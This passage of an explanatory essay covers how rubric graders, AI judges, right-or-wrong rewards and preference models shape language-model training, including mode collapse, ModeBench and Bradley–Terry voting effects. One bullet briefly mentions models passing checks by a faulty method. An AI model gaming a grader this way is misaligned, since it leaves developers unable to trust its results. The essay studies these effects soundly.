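Published systems involve the same kind of choice. Jin and colleagues penalize a web application for each requirement it misses, and the size of the penalty depends on how important the requirement is and how badly the application misses it. If the penalties add up to *P*, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8(1 − *P*). One missed requirement with a penalty of 0.3 therefore gives the same reward, 0.76, as two with penalties of 0.15 each. Jin and colleagues also record which requirement failed and which lines of code were probably responsible, so their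 system keeps more information than the reward alone does.

Rubrics can greatly reduce the first grading error. A criterion such as "clicking the button opens the panel" accepts any code that does so, regardless of the function's name. The second error remains possible, because a summary can meet all four criteria in the table and still be unreadable.

### HealthBench and disagreement among doctors

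HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers to health questions. TechRound reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and collected 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question from the user. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, averaging about ten criteria each and totaling 48,562. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the answer misleads the user. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades the answers against the checklists, and each conversation gets a score between 0 and 1. The scores cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

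Doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria. Usually two doctors judged each pairing of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 pairings. In HealthBench's own comparison, agreement between doctors was 55 to 75 percent, the same range as agreement between doctors and the AI judge.

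Most of the variation in the doctors' verdicts, 81.8 percent, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between doctors, such as how harshly they graded, explained only 2.4 percent, and differences between criteria, such as how well they were written, explained 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict the disagreements from the medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the text of the answer, and had little success.

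The study did find that doctors split more often over borderline answers than over clearly good or bad ones. Part of this result follows from how the study measured quality, which was by the share of doctors who passed an answer. An answer that half of them passed counts as borderline and necessarily divides them. A check designed to reduce this problem found a smaller effect in the same direction.

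The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording as when it had no uncertainty, but they were no higher when medicine itself had no clear answer. Perhaps doctors can agree that an answer should admit real medical uncertainty, but fill in missing details about the patient differently. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, though the result does suggest that some disputes about grades start with an incomplete request.

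The doctors judged only whether an answer met a criterion, so the figures don't show how much they would agree about the weights, such as whether a warning about chest pain should be worth 10 points or 6.

### A rubric system for research reports

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents to search the web and write research reports, which it grades with a tree-shaped rubric. For every open-ended task, the four main branches are following instructions, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A language model adds more specific criteria under each branch and gives every criterion a weight. It does this three times, and the system uses the average weights. Averaging makes the weights steadier, but it doesn't show that a reader would choose the same ones.

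Grading then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a reference report on the same question.
2. An AI judge reads the reference and the new report together, and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every specific criterion.
3. A program combines the marks into a weighted total between 0 and 1 for each report, *J*(new) and *J*(ref).
4. The score is *J*(new) / (*J*(new) + *J*(ref)), so a report that equals the reference gets 0.5.
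5. A score of at least 0.5 earns a rubric reward of 1. Three lower bands, each 0.025 wide, earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and anything below 0.425 earns 0.

The bands are meant to make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations in the score. They do this within each band, but they make the reward more sensitive at the edges. If the reference has a total of 0.80, a report with a total of 0.72 scores about 0.474 and earns 0.5, while a report with 0.73 scores about 0.477 and earns 0.75. At the top, a report that equals the reference and one that is far better both earn 1, so the reward again doesn't record how far an output exceeds the standard.

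The final reward also depends on how many of the report's citations support its claims. If *s* is the rubric reward and *f* is the supported share of the citations that the checker could settle, the final reward is

*R* = 0.75*s* + 0.25*fs*.

Multiplying *f* by *s* prevents a report that fails the task from scoring well because of good citations. But a report with *s* = 1 and no supported citations gets 0.75, and so does a report with *s* = 0.75 and perfect citations. Many readers would strongly prefer the second report, while others might not check any citations. The two reports tie because the designers chose the figures 0.75 and 0.25.

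Xie and colleagues tried two simpler schemes first. In one, the judge marked each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, without a reference. About half the scores were close to 1, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones. In the other, the judge compared each report with one by a stronger model and declared a win, tie or loss. The new report nearly always lost. The same kind of report could get nearly full marks or nearly none, depending on the scheme.

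### How much depends on the judge

Xie and colleagues checked how changing the AI judge that applied their rubrics affected the rankings. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B as judges to rank three reports for each of 45 open-ended tasks. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.674. The two rankings matched on 28 tasks, differed over one pair of reports on 12, and differed over two pairs on 5.

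Each set of three reports forms three pairs, for 135 pairs in all, and the judges disagreed about 22 of them, roughly one in six. Xie and colleagues found that most of these disagreements were about reports with close scores. That is reassuring if close scores mean the reports are about equally good. If they mean the reports are good in different ways, the choice of judge determines which kind the system rewards. The check also involved only two judges and no human rankings.

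Judges agree much more about which model is better overall than about which single output is better. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) covers 105,600 gradings by three AI judges of outputs from 32 models. When the judges ranked the models, their rankings correlated at 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. For individual outputs the correlation was 0.72, and the judges were least consistent about the best ones. Averaging over many outputs cancels out much of the disagreement, so a judge that is good enough for ranking models may be poor at choosing which of two reports to deliver.

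Narrow criteria help a judge be consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one judge graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2 percent of the criteria. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, however, because a judge can repeat a mistake. Comparisons with people give more mixed results. In *LexRubric* (2026), which uses rubrics for legal tasks, an AI judge agreed with legal experts on 79.36 percent of individual items. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an AI judge's scores with the average scores of three people. The correlation was 0.575 for generated images, but only 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for invented acronyms. Such low correlations don't prove that the judge was at fault, since people may also disagree with one another about acronyms.

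In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer wording of disputed criteria improves agreement, using five AI judges from three companies. A language model rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human grades. On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised a standard measure of agreement among the judges by 0.069 but made no detectable difference to their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench and a set of conversations, it had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The clearer criteria for the news summaries may have led the judges to interpret a word such as "relevant" in the same way, but not necessarily as the experts did.

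The wording of the rubric and the instructions to the judge can also matter. In the same study, the panel's agreement with doctors on HealthBench ranged from 0.619 to 0.689 across versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official HealthBench instructions produced the lowest agreement.

### What a pass can establish

Right-or-wrong grades are still meaningful despite these problems, because "this output is acceptable" can be true or false even when many other outputs are acceptable too. For example, if a chair has to hold 120 kilograms, cost less than £80 and fit under a given table, then any chair that does all three passes. Such tests are also quick and cheap to repeat, which is much of their appeal to developers.

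Graders do well with small yes-or-no questions. For tasks with answers that a program can check, Xie and colleagues' system splits the grade into many such questions. They compared 110 of its verdicts with human ones, and 108 agreed. In the other two, the program had passed a wrong answer. The instructions for writing these rubrics forbid naming one entity as the only valid answer when several would meet the conditions. If a task asks for a major concert arena in New York, for example, the rubric must not require Madison Square Garden.

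A pass has a definite meaning only if the grader says what it is a pass for. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, calls these conditions an *evaluation contract*. The contract covers the materials, the task, the criteria, the conclusions that a pass permits and what counts as failure. Jing accepts that a grade can be valid within its contract, but considers it a mistake to use that grade to support a stronger claim without new evidence. Jing imagines a history report that has real citations and passes every factual check, but repeats another historian's view as its main causal claim and doesn't address the evidence against it. The checks are correct, but they don't establish that anyone worked out an interpretation. Jing's argument is conceptual, but METR's studies provide a practical example, since a correct test result can show that a program passes without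 showing that a maintainer would accept the code.

A pass grade is more informative when the grading question names a reader and a purpose. "Is this a good summary?" has no clear answer, but "Would this summary tell a councillor who votes tonight, and hasn't read the report, about the main cost, benefit and objection?" is much closer to a question of fact. Two graders could still disagree about which objection is the main one, but they would be disagreeing about the same thing.

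Asking more yes-or-no questions can recover other lost information. Ten questions, from "At least 1 point for green space?" to "At least 10 points?", are enough to reconstruct a whole-number score out of ten. A grader can also mark a batch of poems as a whole, passing it only if every poem is competent and no two are alike, though someone must then decide what counts as alike. The loss therefore comes more from keeping only one answer than from the yes-or-no form.

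The council could record one grade for each group the car park affects. Suppose the families waiting for homes would accept any plan with at least 5 points for homes, and the neighbours any plan with at least 5 for green space. With the families' grade first, plan A gets (1, 0), B gets (0, 1), C gets (1, 1) and D gets (0, 0). These two yes-or-no grades distinguish all four plans, and only C is acceptable to both groups. If the families needed at least 6 points for homes, C would get (0, 1), the same as B, and no plan would satisfy both groups unless the council relaxed one group's standard.

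## What training on right-or-wrong grades does to equally good answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), developers train a model using a program that gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) calls RLVR the standard approach to mathematical reasoning in language models, and developers also use it for code.

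Suppose a model is asked to name one Spanish-speaking country and answers "Mexico" 30 percent of the time, "Peru" 20 percent and "Brazil" 50 percent. Training should eliminate the wrong answer, "Brazil". It is less obvious how training should affect "Mexico" and "Peru", or how it will.

### Every correct answer earns the same reward

Write π(*y*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) for the reward. The average reward is

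*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*),

which is just the total probability of the correct answers. A model that always says "Mexico" gets 1. So does a model that says "Mexico" and "Peru" half the time each, and so does one that spreads its answers evenly over all twenty or so countries. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the general result: any way of dividing the probability among correct answers is optimal, provided that wrong answers get none.

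*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single answer unless training also rewards randomness. The proof shows only that at least one optimal model does this, and the model that alternates between "Mexico" and "Peru" is a counterexample to the claim. If trained models do settle on one answer, something other than the reward must cause it.

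### A penalty for moving away from the base model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, meaning the model as it stood before this stage of training. If the base model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The KL divergence between two models is zero if they give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. Training maximises the average reward minus β (beta) times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

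To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the quantity

*R*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the new probability is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β).

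With β at 0.2, training multiplies a correct answer's base probability by exp(5), about 148, and a wrong answer's by 1. "Mexico" then has a weight of 0.3 × 148 = 44.5, "Peru" has 29.7 and "Brazil" has 0.5. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.01. Training has nearly eliminated the wrong answer, and "Mexico" and "Peru" are still in the ratio 3:2. A smaller β would make "Brazil" rarer but would not change that ratio, because both correct answers get the same multiplier. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that the ratio is preserved between any equally correct answers.

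The optimum preserves the base model's ratio between correct answers, even when that ratio is lopsided. If the base model had said "Mexico" 49 percent of the time and "Peru" 1 percent, the optimum would be 98 to 2. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue on similar grounds that the penalised objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because every answer the base model could give keeps some probability. That guarantee is very weak, since it also applies to wrong answers such as "Brazil".

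The ratio also stays the same only if the rewards are exactly equal. If a grader gave "Mexico" 1 and "Peru" 0.9, training with a β of 0.2 would multiply the ratio by exp(0.5), or about 1.6, and training with a β of 0.02 would multiply it by about 148. A rubric that awards an extra point for a minor virtue can therefore have a very large effect when the penalty is weak.

### Why one answer takes over in practice

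The formula describes the end point of ideal training with a penalty. Real training uses only a few samples at a time, and developers do not always use a penalty.

In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't matter here. Suppose the model answers "Mexico" five times, "Peru" once and "Brazil" twice, and only "Brazil" is wrong. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. "Mexico" and "Peru" are equally correct, but the update reinforces "Mexico" five times and "Peru" once.

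In the simplest models of training, the push is added to the logarithm of each answer's probability. Equal pushes would therefore preserve the ratio between the two probabilities, even though one answer is more common. Here "Mexico" gets 1.25 and "Peru" gets 0.25, so the ratio grows, and "Mexico" is even more common in the next group of samples.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, express the average effect as

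d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ,

where *p* is an answer's current probability, *a* is its advantage and *t* is training time. When both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, and the more probable answer pulls ahead. With the starting probabilities above and no penalty, the equation gives the following path:

| Mexico | Peru | Brazil | Mexico : Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 3 : 2 |
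| 56.3% | 28.1% | 15.6% | 2 : 1 |
| 72.2% | 24.1% | 3.8% | 3 : 1 |
| 82.6% | 16.5% | 0.9% | 5 : 1 |
| 89.8% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 9 : 1 |

"Peru" gains share at first, while there are many wrong answers to displace, and then loses share to "Mexico", even though both are correct. When "Brazil" has fallen to about 1 percent, the ratio of "Mexico" to "Peru" is 5:1, compared with 3:2 at the penalised optimum. The shift towards "Mexico" slows as errors disappear, because every answer in a group with no errors has an advantage of zero, but it never reverses in this idealised model.

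Training also seldom samples rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1 percent appears in about 15 percent of groups of sixteen, and one with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in fewer than 2 percent. Lochab and colleagues regard the loss of an answer as practically irreversible once it is this rare. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, so a rare answer could still recover, but the reward would not help it do so.

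One correct output can come to dominate even if it starts no more likely than the others. Lochab and colleagues trained a very small model, with three correct outputs and no penalty, so that they could observe every probability exactly. When the outputs started out equally likely, chance made one of them slightly more common in the early samples, and training amplified that difference until it dominated. This is an example of *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few of the many acceptable ones.

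Much of the concentration may happen after training has stopped being useful. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look at the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 99.9 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly extend what the model can solve, but it still makes the model repeat the solutions it already favours.

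Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents this collapse. Sinha and colleagues say the penalty opposes collapse but cannot prevent it. That seems too strong, because their equation leaves out the penalty, which changes the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested a toy problem with 100 possible actions, in which two separate blocks of actions earned a reward, and GRPO kept both blocks whenever there was any penalty. They also tested a method that replaces the grade with an example. The model sees one of its own correct answers and uses it to guide the others. The example is usually a common kind of answer, so this method directly favours similar answers, which a right-or-wrong grade does not. In the toy problem, it collapsed onto one block at every penalty strength.

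### ModeBench

Researchers can measure mode collapse by sorting correct answers into *solution modes*, groups of answers that count as the same solution despite different wording. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark built from five kinds of puzzle for which a program can check an answer and identify its solution mode.

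| Domain | Task | What counts as a different solution | Average number of known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour the blank points of a network so that no two linked points match | A different colouring | 6.27 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.52 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229.44 |
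| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing operations from a menu | A different series of intermediate equations | 5.00 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.19 |

The averages are for the easiest of five levels. Each level has 384 training problems and 128 test problems per domain.

Counting the different solutions in a batch of answers would be misleading, because a model that becomes more accurate has more correct answers to count. ModeBench therefore looks only at the correct answers. If a share *q*₁ of them belongs to the first solution mode, *q*₂ to the second, and so on, then

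diversity = 1 − (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …).

This is the chance that two correct answers, drawn at random, are different solutions. It is 0 if they are always the same and 0.5 if the model splits its correct answers equally between two solutions. In the country example, it is 0.48 at a ratio of 3:2 and about 0.28 at 5:1.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three versions of RLVR in each of the five domains, repeating every run with five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest change was in the Python problems. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one version of the training it did so for as few as 22. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, lost 98 to 99 percent of its additional solutions. Neither a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random,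 nor four times as many samples brought much of its diversity back.

Correct answers to ordinary mathematics problems also become less varied after this kind of training. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), a GRPO-trained model's correct answers were less varied than the base model's on all six benchmarks, by each of three measures.

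ModeBench also covers seven leading commercial models. On the first three levels, they answered 99.1 percent of questions correctly, but their average diversity was only 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.570 for diversity but answered only 27.3 percent of questions correctly. On the harder colouring problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight draws gave an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings. Even with 512 draws per problem, the model found only between one and four solutions on average to Python problems that had hundreds.

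The evidence that RLVR causes the concentration comes from the small models, which were tested before and after training. These commercial results don't show cause and effect, because nobody compared the models with their own earlier versions, and companies also train them in several other ways. The wording of the prompts also accounts for some of the concentration. When the researchers removed a hint from the harder MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly one more solution in every eight correct answers.

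### Replay and inverse probability scaling

One remedy is to store the model's correct solutions so that it doesn't have to rediscover the rarer ones. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep one correct example of each solution mode the model finds, up to sixteen per training problem, and train on these examples with equal weight alongside fresh samples. If the model answered "Peru" once and "Mexico" a thousand times, this *replay* would still give both answers equal weight.

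Adding replay to a standard version of RLVR raised Qwen2.5-3B's average diversity by 0.134 and its chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples by 27.9 percentage points. The standard method learns nothing from a group of samples that are all right or all wrong, and only 1.5 percent of the smallest model's Python groups were mixed. Replay provides something to learn from in the other 98.5 percent, which helps explain the large gain in correct answers. Much of the benefit comes from simply remembering a success, since keeping only the first solution found for each problem gave 58 percent of the smallest model's gain in diversity.

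Replay needs little extra computing, adding 1.1 percent to the total running time for the smallest model. Giving the standard method 50 percent more samples didn't close the gap. However, replay can't find new solutions, and it preserves clumsy solutions as well as elegant ones. Its gain also depends on how a solution mode is defined. When the researchers counted a divisor and its partner, such as 3 and 6 for the number 18, as one solution to the Python problems, replay's gain fell from 0.431 extra solutions per eight answers to 0.075 on the second level and disappeared on the third. In a larger model, with one run per domain, replay produced slightly less diversity on the PantryPlan problems than the standard method did.

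*Inverse probability scaling*, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, instead divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group. In the group of eight above, "Mexico" made up five eighths of the samples and "Peru" one eighth, so each "Mexico" gets 1.6 and the single "Peru" gets 8. The total reward for each country is then 8, so being common is no longer an advantage. In the ideal case, the model ends up giving each answer in proportion to its reward, which would be half "Mexico" and half "Peru" if those were the only correct answers.

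Sinha and colleagues tested the method on problems with many valid hypotheses and counted how many a trained model recovered. On a causal reasoning task, a model trained with GRPO recovered 16 percent and one trained with the new method recovered 44 percent. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 32 and 90 percent. In a search for drug-like molecules, the new method found 7,371 that met a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established method.

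The main drawback is instability. A small group gives a poor estimate of how common an answer is, while in a large group a very rare answer can get a very large reward. Developers can cap the multiplier, but this weakens the correction. With a cap of 5, the "Peru" above would get 5 instead of 8. On the causal task, results ranged from 18 to 44 percent depending on group size and the cap, and bigger groups weren't reliably better. The method also doesn't work directly with training methods that use a separate model to estimate the value of each answer.

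Lochab and colleagues propose a third remedy, an extra penalty for spreading correct answers unevenly. They argue that an even spread is safest because it loses least in the worst case if some correct answers might later become unusable and nobody knows which. In a practical version of this on ModeBench, the researchers withdrew an ingredient or a colour after the model had answered, and models trained with replay were more likely to have another valid answer available.

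An even spread still depends on how people choose to count solution modes. Suppose a developer counts all rhymed sea poems as one mode and divides unrhymed ones into nine. An even spread would then make nine in ten poems unrhymed. If the developer counted all unrhymed poems as one mode too, half would be unrhymed.

### Puzzles, poems and harmless collapse

To use these remedies for poems, a developer would first need a rule for when two poems count as the same solution. If every different text counts as a different answer, for example, each poem in a group of eight makes up one eighth of the group. Inverse probability scaling then multiplies every reward by the same number, which has no effect.

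d'Aliberti and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work, so extending their results to writing or policy is an inference. There is a fair case for it. If many different poems earn the same pass and the model learns from its own samples, the feedback loop should operate on poems too. But most graders of poems don't give every competent poem the same mark, and models also have many more ways to write a poem than to colour a small network. Concentration in creative writing, which researchers have observed directly, may have other causes as well.

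Nor is every loss of variety a loss to anyone. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates mode collapse from three changes that can look like it:

- Probability moves from wrong answers to right ones, as when "Brazil" disappears.
- Training stops rewarding answers that pass the check by a faulty method.
- The wording becomes standard while the range of solutions stays the same, as when a model always writes "Peru" instead of sometimes writing "The answer is Peru".

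Even real collapse can be harmless. A user who wants to know how many divisors 196 has doesn't need five methods, and a teacher may prefer the same method every time. Someone who needs one Spanish-speaking country for a form can use "Mexico".

Collapse matters more when people use several samples. Someone who asks for eight car park plans and gets the same one eight times gains nothing from the last seven. Collapse can also make a model less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the base model solved 87.5 percent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Standard training cut this to 76.7 percent, and training with replay cut it to 85 percent. When thousands of people each ask once, they may all get the same answer without noticing.

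### How the surviving answer was selected

If a model answers "Mexico" every time and assigns it a high probability, that is no evidence that the other correct answers are worse. Training can itself raise a model's confidence. Ma and colleagues found that GRPO raised one model's average confidence in its answers to mathematics problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while also making it more overconfident.

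"Mexico" started with a higher probability than "Peru" because the base model was trained on text that presumably mentions Mexico more often. If the two had started level, chance in the first few samples would have decided which one the model settled on. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different commercial models tend to settle on different solutions to the same puzzles, so mixing the answers of any two models gave more solutions than those models gave on average alone. This is to be expected if each model had settled on whichever solution was ahead early on, but it would be odd if they were all converging on the best one.

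Suppose a developer trains a model to write plans for disused car parks and rewards every plan that is legal and within budget. Flats and parks both pass. If flats are a little more common in the planning documents that the base model learned from, the trained model may propose flats to nearly every council that asks. This could happen even though both options earned the same reward and neither the developer nor the people who would live nearby had compared them.

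## Grading by comparison when people disagree

Right-or-wrong grades don't show which of several acceptable poems readers prefer. To find out, developers often show a rater two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a way of training models to write creatively, makes the usual case for this. People find it more natural to compare two texts than to give one a mark. Both texts also answer the same request, so it matters less that some requests are harder than others.

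### From choices to a reward

Developers train a *preference model* on people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which output people would prefer. The model gives each output a score *r*, which serves as the reward in further training. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

The *Bradley–Terry model* links the scores to the choices. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring output *a* to output *b* is

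*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The odds in favour of *a* are exp(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), so a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

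The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every poem's score would leave them unchanged. The scores therefore don't show whether a poem is any good. If raters compare two terrible poems, one of them still wins. Like marks out of ten, they also can't show that two poems are incomparable.

### How a 60 percent majority becomes a 98 percent default

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the harbour poem to the storm poem. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the best-fitting scores differ by ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Suppose also that the base model writes the two poems equally often, and that developers train it with the KL penalty from the previous section. At the optimum, each base probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), so the odds that the trained model writes the harbour poem rather than the storm poem are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β.

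With β at 1, the trained model writes the harbour poem 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes it 98 percent of the time.

| Raters' split | Reward gap | Share of majority's choice at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 0.040 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75 to 25 | 1.099 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

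The raters and their opinions are the same in every row. The engineers choose β mainly to control how far the model moves from its base, but β also affects how often the model writes the poem the minority prefers. The result also depends on the base model. If it had written the storm poem nine times in ten, training would raise the harbour poem's share to 87 percent with β at 0.1, but only to 14 percent with β at 1.

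Setting β to 1 makes the outputs match the opinions, but it may not please the most people. Suppose the people who ask for poems are divided in the same way as the raters, and the model knows nothing about who is asking. A model that writes the harbour poem 60 percent of the time gives people the poem they prefer in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, of cases. A model that writes it 98 percent of the time gives them the poem they prefer in almost 60 percent of cases, but it disappoints the same 40 percent of people nearly every time. An anthology of a thousand of its poems would also contain only about 17 about storms.

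A 60–40 split can also arise without a dissenting minority, if every rater wavers and would choose the harbour poem six times in ten. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found this wavering when ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again three days later. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. A dataset with one rater per pair can't separate wavering from disagreement. Jiang and colleagues' dataset of open-ended queries, Infinity-Chat, is more informative because 25 people rated each example.

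### Preference learning as a vote

Raters often disagree for reasons missing from the preference model's data, such as who they are or how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these reasons *hidden context*. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. An output's score therefore depends on its average win rate against all the other outputs in the data, not just its closest rival.

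For example, suppose there is a third poem, a limerick about a crab, and ten raters rank the three as follows:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Harbour | Storm | Limerick |
| 3 | Storm | Limerick | Harbour |
| 1 | Limerick | Storm | Harbour |

The harbour poem beats each of the others by six votes to four, and the storm poem beats the limerick by nine to one. The Borda points are 12 for the harbour poem, 13 for the storm poem and 5 for the limerick, so the preference model scores the storm poem highest even though most raters prefer the harbour poem to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same pattern of votes in one of their proofs.

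If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put the storm poem 1.17 points above the limerick and the harbour poem 1.03 points above it. With equal base probabilities and β at 0.1, the trained model writes the storm poem about 81 percent of the time. Without the limerick, it would have written the harbour poem 98 percent of the time. Including the limerick therefore changes which poem the model usually writes, although the model will almost never write the limerick itself.

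This result is defensible. Nobody ranks the storm poem last, while four raters rank the harbour poem last, so the Borda winner arguably has broader appeal. But developers who use Bradley–Terry have seldom chosen a voting rule on purpose, and the winner depends on which other poems are in the data. The rule also rewards tactical voting. If two of the six people who like the harbour poem best pretended to like the storm poem least, the harbour poem would win with 12 points, against 11 for the storm poem and 7 for the third poem.

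Voting also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that makes a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid scheme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most students but very harmful to the few who can't afford college without the grant.

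However developers process the choices, they can't always tell from them which output is better on average. Suppose everyone values one output at 0, while half of people value another at 3 and the other half at −1. The second is better on average, by 1. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, by 1. The choices split 50–50 in both cases, so developers would need other evidence to tell which output does more good, such as raters' reports of how much the answer matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that using this evidence also carries risks, because a system that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

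They also show that the problem disappears when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every output, because preference learning then ranks the outputs by their average value. That assumption is reasonable for raters who are tired or distracted, but not for raters who want different things.

### Typicality bias

Comparisons can narrow a model's outputs even when the raters don't disagree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to choose text that seems familiar. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like things they have met before, and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They represent this *typicality bias* by adding a term to the reward:

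*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*),

where *q*(*y*) is the real quality of output *y*, π₀(*y*) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp((*q*(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*))/β) = π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*q*(*y*)/β).

For equally good outputs the last factor is the same, so the trained model gives each a probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. In the previous section, equal rewards kept "Mexico" and "Peru" at their original ratio of 3:2. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the ratio becomes 9:4. If α is five times β, the power is 6 and "Mexico" gets 92 percent.

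To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. The response rated more helpful tended to be the more typical one, meaning the one with the higher probability under a base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

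The estimate shows a real association, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Raters may have preferred familiar phrases because they were clearer.

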